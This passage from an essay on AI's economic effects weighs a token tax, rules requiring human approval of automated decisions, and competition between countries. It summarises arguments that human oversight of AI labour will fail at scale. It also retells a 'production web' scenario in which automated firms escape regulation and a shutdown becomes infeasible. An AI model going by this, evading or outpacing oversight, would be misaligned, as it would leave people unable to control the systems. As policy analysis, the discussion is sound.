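Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 1, the limit falls from 37.5% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income to less than 5% when labour earns 5%.

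Irwin and colleagues therefore propose studying a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Providers already bill many customers by the token. A 10% tax would raise ten cents on each $1 of tokens sold. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so a provider could not avoid it by moving its data centre abroad.

The tax would apply only to final consumption. A household that spent $20 a month on a chatbot would generate $2 in tax, while a company that spent $20 million on AI to replace its staff would generate nothing. Irwin and colleagues want to exempt businesses so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. But they argue for taxing AI partly because the present system rewards firms for choosing machines over workers, and a tax that exempts firms leaves that reward in place. The tax would also raise no money from a production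 web whose members dealt only with one another. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to a stage when people are still the main consumers. If AI later consumed resources for itself, governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to tax.

Collecting the tax would be difficult too. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to verify the number of tokens, or else to charge an average amount for each type of model, with direct inspection of the model as a last resort. They acknowledge that reliable methods for the first two don't exist yet. A company could also run a freely available model on its own chips, where cloud companies couldn't monitor it. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such users.

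### Requiring a person's approval

A rule that a person must approve important decisions would protect the human role in allocating capital if that person had time to think. Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need over 100 full-time reviewers. It could instead pay one person to approve them all, one every three seconds. That might satisfy the rule, but the software would be making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight of AI labour to fail because the work will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to follow.

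Human approval is more practical for large, infrequent decisions. A month's review of a factory that takes three years to build adds less than 3% to the schedule, but even a minute's review would end high-frequency trading. A person can also contribute knowledge that the software lacks, as when an employee stopped Anthropic's shopkeeping agents from signing an illegal onion contract.

### Competition between countries

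A country that adopts these remedies may lose ground to one that doesn't. In one version of the production web story, regulators demand detailed reports from automated firms and their banks. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Delaware faces a milder form of this competition over its proposal for companies run by AI, since Texas and Nevada want the same business.

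Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more firms and countries gain by evading it. But some remedies cost far more than others. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and each grows at a rate proportional to the share of output it reinvests. One reinvests 99%, and the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its people. When the first economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second is about 69% as large. If the second country also reinvested 99%, but a rule requiring human approval halved its growth rate, its economy would be only 1% as large.

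Supporting people would cost more during the transition, when they still consumed much of the output. If one of the two countries reinvested 40% of its output and the other reinvested only 30% so it could support its people more generously, the second would end up a tenth as large as the first. Transfers are therefore easiest to afford once the machine economy is enormous, but by then people may have less power to demand them.

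Countries can also act together. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to resist token taxes, and note that Washington threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. They suggest a coalition, citing the European Union, which adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Companies accept such rules largely because they want to sell to Europeans. A coalition would have less bargaining power if firms earned most of their revenue from one another, so it would do better to negotiate while its citizens are still valuable customers.
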